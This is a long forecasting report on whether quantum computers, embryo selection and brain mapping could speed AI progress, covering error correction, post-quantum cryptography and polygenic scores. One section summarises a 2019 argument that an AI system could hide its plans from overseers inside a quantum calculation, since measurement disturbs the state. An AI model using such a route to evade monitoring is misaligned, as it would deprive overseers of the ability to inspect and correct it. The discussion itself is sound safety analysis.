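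A Grover-style search could look for the best of many answers that a trained model might give, but the quantum computer would have to run the model as part of each query. Producing one word fragment with a 500-billion-parameter model takes about 10^12 operations. At a million quantum operations a second, the break-even time against one H100 would rise from 17 minutes to 32 million years. Even at a billion operations a second, it would be 32 years.

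Oracle sketching seems a better match for preparing training data, where developers use classifiers to separate useful text from junk, but these classifiers already fit easily into ordinary memory. Memory does constrain the running of large models, whose weights often take up many chips, but Zhao and colleagues' theorems cover linear classifiers and similar methods, not the multilayer networks inside language models.

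For now, the best estimate of the gain in effective compute is m = 1, which saves no time. With effective compute growing 15x a year, even a discovery that eliminated a tenth of the computation would raise m to only 1.11 and save two weeks. Saving ten months would take an algorithm that cut the computation for all of training tenfold, and nobody has a candidate. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, nevertheless expect advanced AI systems to use quantum computation. Neven works at Google and is one of Zhao's co-authors, so he knows both the evidence and the commercial hopes.

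The evidence is better for data that come from quantum systems. Chang and Cerezo report that quantum machine learning has measurably improved how experimenters extract information from such data, which don't need the loading step that is so difficult for text. Language models learn from text, so this would help them only indirectly, for example if it led to better materials for chips.

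## When useful quantum computers may arrive, and their indirect effects on AI

Quantum computers might affect AI even if no AI model ever runs on one. They could produce chemical data for training scientific AI, help find better materials for chips and batteries, or break the encryption that protects AI companies' models and data. Quantum computers still make too many errors to do any of this usefully. IBM and Quantinuum plan to have machines reliable enough for long calculations by 2029.

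### The machines of late 2026

Heat and vibration easily disturb physical qubits, so engineers repeatedly check the group of physical qubits that forms each logical qubit for errors. Larger groups can correct more errors but also have more of them, so enlarging a group helps only if the physical qubits' error rate is already low enough.

In October 2026 Quantinuum announced the lowest logical error rate so far. Its Helios computer uses 98 electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. In a memory test it had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. The error rate fell about twelvefold when Quantinuum used 19 physical qubits instead of 7, and twelvefold again with 37.

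Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion, as The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports. That figure is consistent with error rates continuing to fall twelvefold each time the group of physical qubits encoding a logical qubit is enlarged. Getting from five errors per million to one per trillion would then take six or seven more enlargements, and each logical qubit would need roughly 270 to 330 physical ones. But nobody has tested groups that large, and Helios has room for only two groups of 37.

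Calculating with logical qubits is also harder than storing information in them. A simple operation between two logical qubits on Helios failed about seven times in 100,000. At that rate, a calculation with 100 million operations would contain about 7,000 errors.

IBM has used more logical qubits with weaker protection against errors. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago ran 70 logical qubits through 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, operations that are hard for ordinary computers to simulate (IBM, 2026). The logical error rates were ten times lower than the physical ones. The calculation took 15 minutes and was out of reach for the leading methods on ordinary computers, but it was a benchmark with no practical use.

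Other groups use neutral atoms, which they hold and move with lasers. A Harvard-led team combined the main ingredients of error correction in a system of 448 atoms, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025). Dolev Bluvstein, the study's lead author, said that many technical challenges remained before anyone could build a machine with millions of qubits.

These designs differ greatly in speed. Superconducting chips such as Willow check for errors about once every microsecond, while trapped ions and neutral atoms often take around a thousand times as long. A logical operation usually needs several rounds of checking, so 10,000 logical operations a second is a reasonable guess for an early superconducting machine. The other designs may be much slower.

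| Developer | Type of qubit | Result so far | Next large goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Superconducting circuits | 70 logical qubits in a benchmark | Starling in 2029, with about 200 logical qubits |
| Quantinuum | Trapped ions | Five errors per million rounds in memory | Apollo by 2029 |
| Google | Superconducting circuits | 772 errors per million rounds in memory | A machine with about a million physical qubits |
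| Harvard, working with QuEra | Neutral atoms | Error correction with 448 atoms | Scaling up to far more atoms |
| Atom Computing | Neutral atoms | 24 entangled logical qubits in 2024, with Microsoft | A design for DARPA to test |

### How believable the dates are

IBM's plan is the most specific. Starling should run 100 million operations on its 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* (2026). That is about 35,000 times as many operations as in the July benchmark. The machine needs about 12 refrigerated modules, and IBM had joined two by August, according to El Español's *IBM avanza en su ordenador cuántico tolerante a fallos* (2026). IBM also has to link many chips. In tests, operations between chips joined by its new couplers succeeded 99.3% of the time. The schedule faces an earlier test in 2027, when IBM plans to link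 several processors into a computer with at least 1,000 usable qubits.

The best outside check comes from DARPA, the American military's research agency, which has evaluated designs from more than 20 companies since 2024. It is assessing whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" machine by 2033, meaning one whose results are worth more than it costs. In March 2026 the programme's director said this now seemed likely, though he couldn't tell which team would succeed (Collins (2026), in *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*). By October, IBM, IonQ, Atom Computing and Diraq had joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in the final stage, where government engineers test the hardware instead of reviewing plans.

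DARPA's view deserves more weight than a company's roadmap, since the agency sees confidential designs and doesn't sell quantum computers. But a machine can be worth its cost to chemists and still be useless for training AI models. The research firm Gartner predicts that no large business AI workload will run on quantum hardware by 2028, and that quantum computers will have too few logical qubits for economically viable AI through 2030 (Davison, 2026, *AI workloads won't run at scale on quantum hardware soon*). Experts don't expect widespread commercial quantum machine learning within a decade, according to *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, a post on the OECD's AI blog.

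Gartner's 2028 forecast looks very likely to hold, because even the companies' targets are a year later. Its 2030 forecast probably holds too. If Starling used all 100 million of its operations on a Grover search, it could search at most about 10^16 possibilities. One H100 chip could check that many in ten seconds if each check took one operation.

Some claim that quantum hardware can already speed up AI training. The telecoms company Telstra cut training times for its AI models by 90% with chips from SQC, an Australian quantum company, according to Hindustan Times' *AI and quantum computers will be frenemies*. But these chips help to model noisy, fast-changing systems, which is very different from training a language model, and Telstra is an investor in SQC. In 2013 Google and NASA opened a laboratory to train machine-learning systems on a D-Wave quantum computer, but a year later a paper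 found that the machine did no better than an ordinary GPU.

### Training data from simulated molecules

Simulating molecules suits a quantum computer much better than learning from text does, because a molecule's electrons are themselves in a superposition of many arrangements. If electrons could occupy 100 places, the number of arrangements can approach 2^100, or about 10^30, which is far too many for an ordinary computer to store. A quantum computer can represent each place with one qubit.

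The simulation avoids the loading and readout problems that spoil many quantum algorithms for machine learning. The input is short, just the positions and types of the atoms. The computer prepares an approximate state of the electrons and lets it evolve under the same forces as in the real molecule. The speed at which the state's phase rotates gives its energy, so the output can be a single number.

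Researchers could repeat this for many molecules and train an ordinary neural network to predict the energy from the atoms' positions. The network would then estimate the energies of new molecules in a fraction of a second, without a quantum computer. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, cite proofs that adding data from quantum computers can make an ordinary model more powerful than any that relies on ordinary computation alone. They also warn that quantum computing has very few applications that anyone has worked out in detail, though simulation is one of them.

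The difficulty is producing enough data. David Cox, who runs AI models at IBM, says that a model for predicting chemical reactions needs millions of examples. At 10,000 operations a second, a simulation using Starling's full 100 million operations would take 2.8 hours, so one machine could finish about 3,200 a year. A million simulations would take more than 300 years. Even at a million operations a second, they would take just over three years, assuming each molecule needs only one run.

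Laboratories will probably use data from early quantum computers to correct and test AI models rather than to train them from scratch. A laboratory could train a model on millions of fast, approximate calculations, then adjust it with a few thousand accurate ones from a quantum computer. This would help most where the usual approximations fail, such as in some catalysts and magnetic materials whose electrons interact strongly, because a model trained only on approximate data would tend to learn its errors.

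But AI models may solve many of the valuable problems before the accurate data arrive. They can already learn from ordinary simulations and laboratory measurements, and they don't have to be exact to be useful. A chemist looking for a better battery material mainly needs a model to rank good candidates near the top, because the laboratory will test them anyway. Isomorphic Labs and CuspAI are already building such models. CuspAI's co-founder Chad Edwards used to be a senior leader at Quantinuum and changed fields because AI was advancing so fast.

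Edwards and Cox both have companies to promote. Cox thinks quantum computers will always be needed for some problems. Both could be right if AI finds most of the useful materials first and quantum computers help with the hardest ones. Either way, more accurate chemistry could improve a language model only indirectly, by leading to something AI developers can use, such as a better chip.

### From a simulation to a factory

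A simulation can identify a promising material, but most of the work of bringing it to market comes afterwards.

| Step | What has to happen | How much simulation could help |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | Predict the material's properties | A great deal |
| Making a sample | Find a recipe that works in the laboratory | Somewhat |
| Building a test device | Make a working transistor or battery cell | Somewhat, by explaining failures |
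| Fitting the production process | Make sure it survives the other manufacturing steps and doesn't contaminate them | A little |
| Testing its lifetime | Run many devices until they wear out | Very little |
| Expanding production | Order equipment, find suppliers and reduce defects | Hardly at all |

In the 1990s, chipmakers began looking for a replacement for silicon dioxide, the insulating layer in transistors, which was becoming too thin to stop current leaking through. Intel didn't start selling processors with a hafnium-based replacement until 2007. Hooker puts the lead time for hardware made from new materials at 10 to 20 years, so a candidate material found using Starling in 2030 would reach data centres between 2040 and 2050.

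By then it would have to compete with much better chips. If performance per dollar kept improving 1.49x a year, ordinary chips would be 54 times better after ten years. A material that doubled the performance of all AI hardware on top of that would save three to five months at today's rate of progress. It might save no time if quantum simulation became one of the tools chipmakers need to sustain the trend.

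New battery materials have a shorter route to market than new chip materials, which have to survive hundreds of chipmaking steps. Better batteries would help AI developers run data centres on solar power without waiting for a grid connection. But testing whether a battery can last ten years of daily charging, or 3,650 cycles, still takes two and a half years at four cycles a day. Any solar sites built before 2030 will therefore have to use batteries that already exist or are close to production.

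### Breaking encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that anyone can listen to. Most of it depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem on elliptic curves. Shor's algorithm would solve both problems quickly on a large enough quantum computer. An attacker could then read private messages, or forge the digital signatures that prove a software update comes from its real maker.

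Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break widely used encryption have fallen quickly. In 2019 researchers at Google and in Sweden estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a common encryption system based on factoring, would take 20 million physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google reduced the estimate to under a million in 2025. In March 2026 Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, providing about 1,200 logical qubits, could break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption in minutes. A team from Caltech and the startup Oratomic argued the same month that as few as 10,000 neutral atoms could be enough, though the attack would take far longer.

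Part of the reduction comes from denser error-correcting codes. Tomašev and colleagues explain that earlier codes suited chips on which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, and used many physical qubits for each logical one. Neutral atoms can interact over longer distances, which makes more efficient codes practical. The 10,000 figure is a theoretical estimate for a machine that hasn't been built, and the hardware would still have to correct errors in real time and cope with lost atoms. Starling, with 200 logical qubits, would have about a sixth of the number needed for Google's attack.

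The American government is already moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, though forecasts of when they will arrive differ. Past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, carries out an executive order of 22 June 2026 that speeds up the move. Sensitive federal systems must use the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, and the rest must follow by 2035. In October the standards agency NIST confirmed that it will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

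In the newest guidance, issued on 2 December, the National Security Agency told operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* lists the steps, including taking inventory of existing cryptography, updating web connections and reissuing certificates. These orders don't bind most AI companies unless they sell to the government. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among eight companies that publicly supported a faster move, according to Mynavi News' *米NSA、耐量子暗号への移行加速を勧告 IT・AI大手8社が共同声明で支持* (2026).

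### What the migration costs AI companies

AI companies have to protect model weights, customers' conversations, links between data centres, and the software that starts up their chips. Some of this is already fairly safe. Companies usually encrypt large files with symmetric methods, in which both sides use the same secret key, and NIST believes that its approved versions will withstand quantum computers. A thief who stole encrypted model weights would still need the key. But if the company sent the key over a connection vulnerable to quantum attack, and the thief recorded the traffic, a quantum computer could recover the key years later.

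This tactic, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", threatens customers' data more than the value of old models. Suppose a spy recorded a model's encrypted weights in 2026 and decrypted them in 2033. If effective compute had kept growing 15x a year, the newest models would use more than 100 million times as much as the stolen one, which would be of little commercial interest. But a medical conversation recorded at the same time could still be just as private.

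Signatures are a bigger problem for hardware. Some chips check that their software is genuine with a built-in method that nobody can replace after the chip leaves the factory. An H100-class chip can be worth running for nearly seven years, so one installed in 2027 might still be in use in 2033.

The migration itself shouldn't slow AI much. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with a leading new method, compared with 64 with a modern elliptic-curve one. Computers do this once at the start of a connection, so the extra data hardly matters when the connection then carries billions of bytes. The migration mostly takes engineers' time. If a developer lost as much as 1% of its effective compute to the work, progress would be delayed by a little over a day.

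It may have to do some of the work twice, however. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. At the key sizes in use, it needs far more computing than older methods that are already impractical. Still, Anthropic said it had become less confident in the long-run security of this kind of mathematics. The panel advised organisations to keep migrating but to combine methods based on different mathematics, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports. Going back to RSA would be worse, because breaking it takes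 far fewer quantum resources.

### Sevilla and Moreno's question about alignment

*Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (Sevilla and Moreno, 2019) concluded that researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mostly didn't need to understand quantum computing.

They treated a quantum computer as a black box that runs some calculations faster. They argued that alignment was held up by the lack of a precise statement of the problem, which faster calculation wouldn't provide. The same reasoning applied to making AI more capable. Quantum computing might suddenly make known but inefficient algorithms practical, which they called a "compute overhang", but it was unlikely to produce new insights into intelligence.

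Sevilla and Moreno saw more reason for concern about active oversight, which means monitoring an AI system and stopping it if something looks wrong. Measuring a quantum state disturbs it, so an overseer couldn't efficiently inspect a quantum calculation while it was running. An AI system might use this to hide its plans, and doing so would look less suspicious than encrypting its ordinary memory for no obvious reason. Quantum computing could also help oversight if the overseer had a quantum computer and the AI system didn't. They thought these issues mattered little at the time because most alignment research was about designing the right incentives rather than active oversight.

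That last premise is no longer true. Much current safety research consists of oversight, such as reading a language model's written reasoning or examining the activity inside its network. If advanced AI ran on quantum hardware, the measurement problem would now affect a large part of the field. The conclusion still holds, but now because language models run entirely on ordinary chips and nobody has a good quantum substitute for their calculations. A model that only called a quantum computer to simulate a molecule would be as open to inspection as before.

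The compute overhang also looks less likely than it did in 2019. Sevilla and Moreno didn't consider how slowly a quantum computer performs each step. This slowness cancels out a quadratic speedup on any AI job of realistic length. They left open whether quantum computers might improve ordinary chips through materials science, and no quantum computer has yet been reliable enough to test this.

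## Whether biotechnology could produce more capable AI researchers in time

Biotechnology could speed up AI progress by making AI researchers more capable. Researchers find better algorithms and decide which experiments to run, so more capable ones should get more out of the same chips. But the best-understood method, choosing embryos by their genes, adds only a few IQ points, and a child born in 2027 won't start doing research until about 2050. Many forecasters expect AI to match human researchers well before then.

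### What better researchers are worth

Douglas and Verstyuk's production function implies that making every researcher 10% more productive would raise research output by roughly 8%, if a researcher who becomes twice as productive counts as two researchers.

If raw compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, algorithms account for ln(3)/ln(15), or 41%, of each year's AI progress. If algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research output, each extra 1% of output advances AI by an additional 1.5 days a year. Making all AI researchers 10% more productive would save about 12 days a year, or two months over five years. Doubling their productivity would save 3.6 months a year.

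These figures are probably too high. New ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers who think of experiments faster still need chips to run them on.

### Drugs, implants and gene therapy

**Drugs** would work soonest, because people who are already researchers could take them. Kokotajlo noted in 2020 that existing study drugs such as modafinil didn't seem to have sped up science much in any field. He thought new drugs might do better, and that medicine could also help by extending the years in which researchers do their best work. *SRG 4*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports a guess by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, who wouldn't be surprised if creatine, a common supplement, gave normal people 3 extra IQ points.

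**Brain–computer interfaces** could also help working adults. By 2014 they had let paralysed patients communicate and control robot arms. Bostrom nevertheless doubted that they would make healthy people much smarter, according to *SRG 4*. Implants carry serious health risks, and eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain well. The brain's own processing is probably a tighter limit. Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another looks infeasible because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

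**Gene therapy in adults** would also avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but it looks much harder. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so a therapy would have to make many edits in a large share of the brain's billions of cells. Some variants probably matter only while the brain is developing. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells genetic tests for embryos, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away" even in embryos.

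### The gain from choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each one's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = σ × E(n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of predicted scores among one couple's embryos, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. E(n) is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

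Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. Choosing the best of ten would then add about 11.5 points on average (7.5 × 1.54). Their simulation of 10 million couples gave the same result, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper.

To use a real predictor instead, σ has to come from its accuracy. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and siblings differ by only half as much genetic variance as unrelated people do. If a score explains a fraction r² of the differences in IQ, then

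σ = 15 × √(r²/2)

A spread of 7.5 points requires a polygenic score that explains 50% of the variance (an r² of 50%), and no existing score comes close. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that explained 4.3%. Herasight's newer score explains 16.4% of the variance in one kind of intelligence test among unrelated people, according to the company's preprint *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*.

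Two independent analyses estimate how good such scores could become. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common genetic variants can explain 33% or more of the variance, based on existing test scores. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates a limit of 14%, based on a large study of siblings.

| Predictor | Variance explained (r²) | Spread among embryos | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
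|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 7.5 points | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Limit estimated from the general population | 33% | 6.1 points | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Herasight's score, if it works equally well among siblings | 16.4% | 4.3 points | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Limit estimated from siblings | 14% | 4.0 points | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Karavani and colleagues' score | 4.3% | 2.2 points | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |

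Karavani and colleagues also simulated embryos from real people's genomes and got slightly smaller gains of about 2.5 points from five embryos and 3 from ten. Another company, Heliospect, could add around 3–7 points, according to *How to Make Superbabies*, an article by advocates of genetic enhancement.

### Why real gains are smaller

Existing polygenic scores miss most of the genetic differences that affect intelligence. Better data will help, but the gain grows only with the square root of the variance a score explains, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much.

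Scores also tend to predict less well among siblings. A score built from unrelated people partly reflects ancestry and the home that parents provide, which siblings share. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* found that about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families. If Herasight's score explained half as much variance among siblings as the table assumes, the best of ten would gain 4.7 points instead of 6.6. Weaker prediction among siblings is probably also one reason for the wide gap between the two estimated limits, though imperfect intelligence tests make any score look weaker than it is.

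Most couples also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from. A typical IVF cycle yields five viable ones, and Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by some of the researchers behind the 2019 study, points out that the number falls with the mother's age and that some embryos don't lead to a birth. Even going from ten embryos to 1,000 would only about double the gain.

The gain from selecting embryos is an average, and individual results vary widely. Karavani and colleagues considered a couple of average intelligence using a much better genetic score, one that explained 15% of the variance in IQ. The best of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106, with a likely range of 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of being below average. They also tested a height score on 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest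 in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five, as Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reported.

Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, possibly because of better nutrition, less lead and smaller families. A six-point gain equals about two decades of that rise, and only the selected children would get it.

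### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Much larger gains would require selecting more than once. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It could repeat this several times before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less.

If each round of embryo selection added six IQ points, five rounds would add 30. This estimate is naive because repeated selection uses up genetic variation, and a score built from data on ordinary people may become less accurate as the embryos' genomes become more unusual. Still, *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on an effective altruism website, says the method could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations, each of which is 15 points for IQ.

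The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. The method would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people raising them. Shulman and Bostrom expected this to deter some parents.

Repeated embryo selection saves generations of breeding, but the last embryo still has to grow up. If the method worked in 2035, five rounds would take until mid-2037. The resulting child, born in 2038, would begin research around 2061, eleven years later than a child selected with today's methods would.

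### Objections to selecting embryos

The evidence on selecting embryos for intelligence comes mostly from models, because no child selected this way has yet grown up. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic screening as experimental for this reason. Selection could also have side effects. Carmi Lab notes that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of anorexia and autism. Parents who also select against disease would get a smaller gain in intelligence, since the embryo with the best score for one trait often won't have the best score for another.

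In one large British dataset, variants that seemed to raise a child's IQ directly tended to have the opposite association when the parents carried them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* suggests that a hidden bias in the studies may explain this puzzling result, and that the bias could also distort the polygenic scores.

Many of the ethical objections concern inequality and the history of eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder in the twentieth century. IVF is expensive and physically demanding, and the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, so the benefits would go mainly to people already well off. Critics also worry that selection would stigmatise people with unwanted traits and change what it means to be a parent. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos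 for desirable traits*, argue that companies already sell these tests with dangerously little regulation.

These objections matter for the forecast as well as the ethics, because embryo selection can affect AI research only if many parents use it or the gains are very large.

### Whether the children would arrive in time

A child born in 2027 will be 23 in 2050, about the age at which people start a doctorate. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive fall both before and after 2050.

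Some forecasters with short timelines expect an automated coder, an AI system that can take over an AI company's programming, within a few years. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as the predicted date for the first general AI system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century, and its median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2047. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century, so their answers imply about a 60% chance that it won't exist by 2050. But the Institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in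 every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over AI research before it met that standard. The Institute also thinks, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

If AI matches human researchers in the 2030s, embryo selection can't contribute. Only drugs, implants or adult gene therapy could act in time, and none of them has produced a large improvement in cognitive ability.

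Even if progress takes until 2050 or later, ordinary embryo selection would do little. Suppose 1% of children are selected and gain six IQ points each. About 3.5 times as many of them would have an IQ above 145 as would without selection, raising the total number of people above that level by 2.5%. If all AI research depended on such people, output would rise by 2%, worth three days a year. That gain would not arrive until nearly the end of the century, when researchers of every age would come from generations in which 1% had been selected.

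If AI progress took that long, it would probably have slowed by then, which would make better researchers more valuable. If compute had stopped growing, all remaining progress would come from research, and the same 2% would save a week a year.

Repeated selection could have a much larger effect. If 1% of children gained 30 points, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would more than double. Under the same assumptions, research output would rise by about 85%. If compute had stopped growing, each year would then bring almost two years' worth of progress at the old rate. This could matter a great deal, but only if repeated selection works, a noticeable share of parents use it, and human researchers are still important to AI well after 2060.

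### Enhancement as an alternative to fast AI

Some people want to enhance humans because they think AI is advancing too fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013) described repeated embryo selection as strategically important for developing safe AI. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion argued that much smarter people might solve problems that threaten humanity's survival, if humanity lasted long enough for them to grow up.

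Enhancement might also help AI safety more than it speeds up AI. Kokotajlo suggested that genetic changes could favour projects that depend on "genius" over those that depend on money or experience. Scaling up a model takes a lot of money, but working out how to make a very capable system safe may depend more on rare insight.

But nobody can ensure that enhanced people would work on safety. Some might find algorithms that speed up AI progress, and AI companies would pay them well to do so. Another participant objected that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas.

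The plan also needs more time than AI developers may allow. Children selected in 2027 could contribute only if governments held back advanced AI until at least 2050, and repeated selection would take another decade or more. A pause of five or ten years would give today's researchers more time but wouldn't produce any enhanced ones. Someone who expects AGI after 2060 has a better reason to invest in enhancement, since no pause would be necessary. Even the participant who proposed looking into enhancement didn't think money should move to it from AI safety, because AI safety had so little funding at the time.

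## Brain maps, brain emulation and computing with living neurons

Brain research could help AI even if it doesn't make people smarter. Researchers might copy a learning method from the brain, build a computer model of a particular brain, or use living neurons in place of chips. A better learning method could help soonest, because developers might be able to run it on chips they already own. A working model of a human brain is probably decades away, and computers made of living neurons are still far weaker than ordinary chips.

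### Algorithms borrowed from the brain

Neural networks are the best-documented case. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If it has two inputs that each count as 1, a threshold of 2 makes it fire only when both are on, and a threshold of 1 makes it fire when either is. Networks of these neurons can therefore perform logical operations.

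In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds used vacuum tubes to build a small network that learned from rewards, and in 1957 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, which adjusted the weights of its inputs when it made mistakes (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). The units in today's language models still add up weighted inputs.

There is little doubt that neuroscience influenced artificial neural networks, since McCulloch and Pitts set out to describe "nervous activity" and used the phrase in their paper's title. But backpropagation, the method used to train these networks, came from mathematics and engineering, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains do anything quite like it. Neural networks also took almost 70 years, and the arrival of GPUs, to produce major results.

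More recent claims are harder to confirm. In 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network in which one part works slowly and another quickly. The company said it took this design from the brain, where regions work at different speeds. With only 27 million parameters, the model did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. But when ARC Prize, which runs the test, replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, the score fell by only a few percentage points, so the brain-inspired design contributed little. Much of the gain came from having the model revise its answer repeatedly.

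AI researchers could still have a lot to learn from the brain. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while large language models train on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. If a brain-like method cut the computation needed for training by the same factor, the gain would equal more than four years of progress at the trend rate of 15-fold a year (ln(100,000)/ln(15)).

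That is close to a best case, because the brain may do far more computation per word than a language model does, and evolution gave children a head start that training would have to replace. Nobody knows how the brain learns from so little data. A method that suits neurons might also run badly on GPUs, as capsule networks do, and so lose what Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

### From a living brain to a wiring map

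Whole-brain emulation is more ambitious and aims to build a computer model that behaves as a particular brain does, for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

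Researchers start by recording neurons' activity while the animal is alive, because the next steps destroy the brain. They preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images must be detailed enough to show the thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals), which are about 50 nanometres wide.

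Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. A one-millimetre axon can pass through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can split one neuron in two or merge two into one. People have to find and correct these errors, a step called proofreading. The finished wiring map is called a connectome.

| Map | Neurons | Connections (synapses) | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | 300 | Thousands | Traced by hand |
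| Female fruit fly, brain | About 130,000 | About 50 million | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | About 166,000 | Over 100 million | Complete |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human, one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | About 16,000 cells | 150 million | 104 cells in the first release |

The newest complete map is of the male fruit fly, made by the Janelia research campus with Google and other partners (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*). It covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, so researchers can follow signals on their way to the legs and wings.

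The mouse map comes from MICrONS, a project that the American intelligence agencies' research arm set up in 2016. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions of 80 minutes, then imaged the same tissue, which lets scientists compare a neuron's activity with its connections. The images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes), though they cover only 0.2% of the mouse's brain.

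### How far costs have to fall

Proofreading has been the largest expense. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting one difficult neuron in the MICrONS data takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. At that price, correcting all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $28 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, because about three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple.

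The full cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the roundworm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. It uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain, or $14 and $1.16 per neuron.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse brain (70 million neurons) | Human brain (86 billion neurons) |
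|---|---|---|
| $400, proofreading one difficult mouse neuron | $28 billion | $34 trillion |
| $100, recent zebrafish work | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $14, the mouse budget | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1.16, the human budget | $81 million | $100 billion |

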